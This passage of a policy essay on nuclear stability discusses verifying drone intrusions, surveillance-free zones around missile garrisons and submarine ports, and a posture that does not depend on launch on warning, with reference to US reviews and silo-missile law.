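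Each side could use its own radar tracks to check the distances, but not to learn why a drone had crossed the line. A government could send one over a missile base on purpose and blame the software. After a few such excuses, its rival would have little reason to believe an honest one. The American–Chinese channel has the same weakness. In The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either country would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack.

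Limits on surveillance near nuclear forces would protect second-strike capability more directly than promises of human control. Two rivals might agree to keep drones out of a zone around each missile garrison but still photograph the zone by satellite once a day. They would keep most of their strategic warning but lose some of their ability to follow a launcher from minute to minute. Radar might detect a drone inside the zone, but a high-flying drone could look in from outside, and nobody could check what software did with the satellite pictures.

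The main difficulty is that a state has to tell its rival where the zones are. This does no harm at a garrison that everyone can already find. But a zone around the forest where the launchers hide would tell an attacker where to search, so the launchers would lose their protection just when they needed it. Zones make more sense around submarine ports, whose locations are public. If a submarine could leave port without an undersea vehicle following it, the ocean would hide it. The port's owner could also search its own waters and display any vehicle it caught.

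### Removing the deadline

A posture that does not require launch on warning would give leaders the most time, because they would not have to decide before the incoming missiles landed. The Department of Defense claimed in 2022 that the United States already partly had such a posture. The Department said the country kept the ability to launch during an attack but did not rely on it, and it expected leaders to have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. Brown and Lewis's proposal to plan for a delayed response would go further.

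A rival cannot see what a president has told the military to plan for. Inspectors could more easily confirm that a country had taken missiles off alert or stored the warheads elsewhere. But in the same 2022 review, American officials objected to further steps of this kind, arguing that lower alert levels could tempt an enemy to attack or to raise its own readiness as a form of pressure. India, by contrast, has sponsored a UN resolution against high alert levels since 1998.

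The American objection does not apply to Brown and Lewis's plan, which leaves the missiles ready to fire. A better objection is that the United States might lose its silo missiles while it waited. It could reduce that worry by depending less on silos, but Congress has made this harder. The defence act signed in December 2025 made the minimum of 400 deployed silo missiles permanent law, as the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains. The act also requires the Air Force to keep all 450 launch facilities. A president could still wait and accept the possible loss, because the submarines at sea could retaliate.

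No rival has to agree to such a change, which makes it easier for the United States than a treaty. The change would be much harder for a government whose few missiles might all be destroyed within an hour. That government would first need forces that could survive an attack, and its rivals may not want it to have them.
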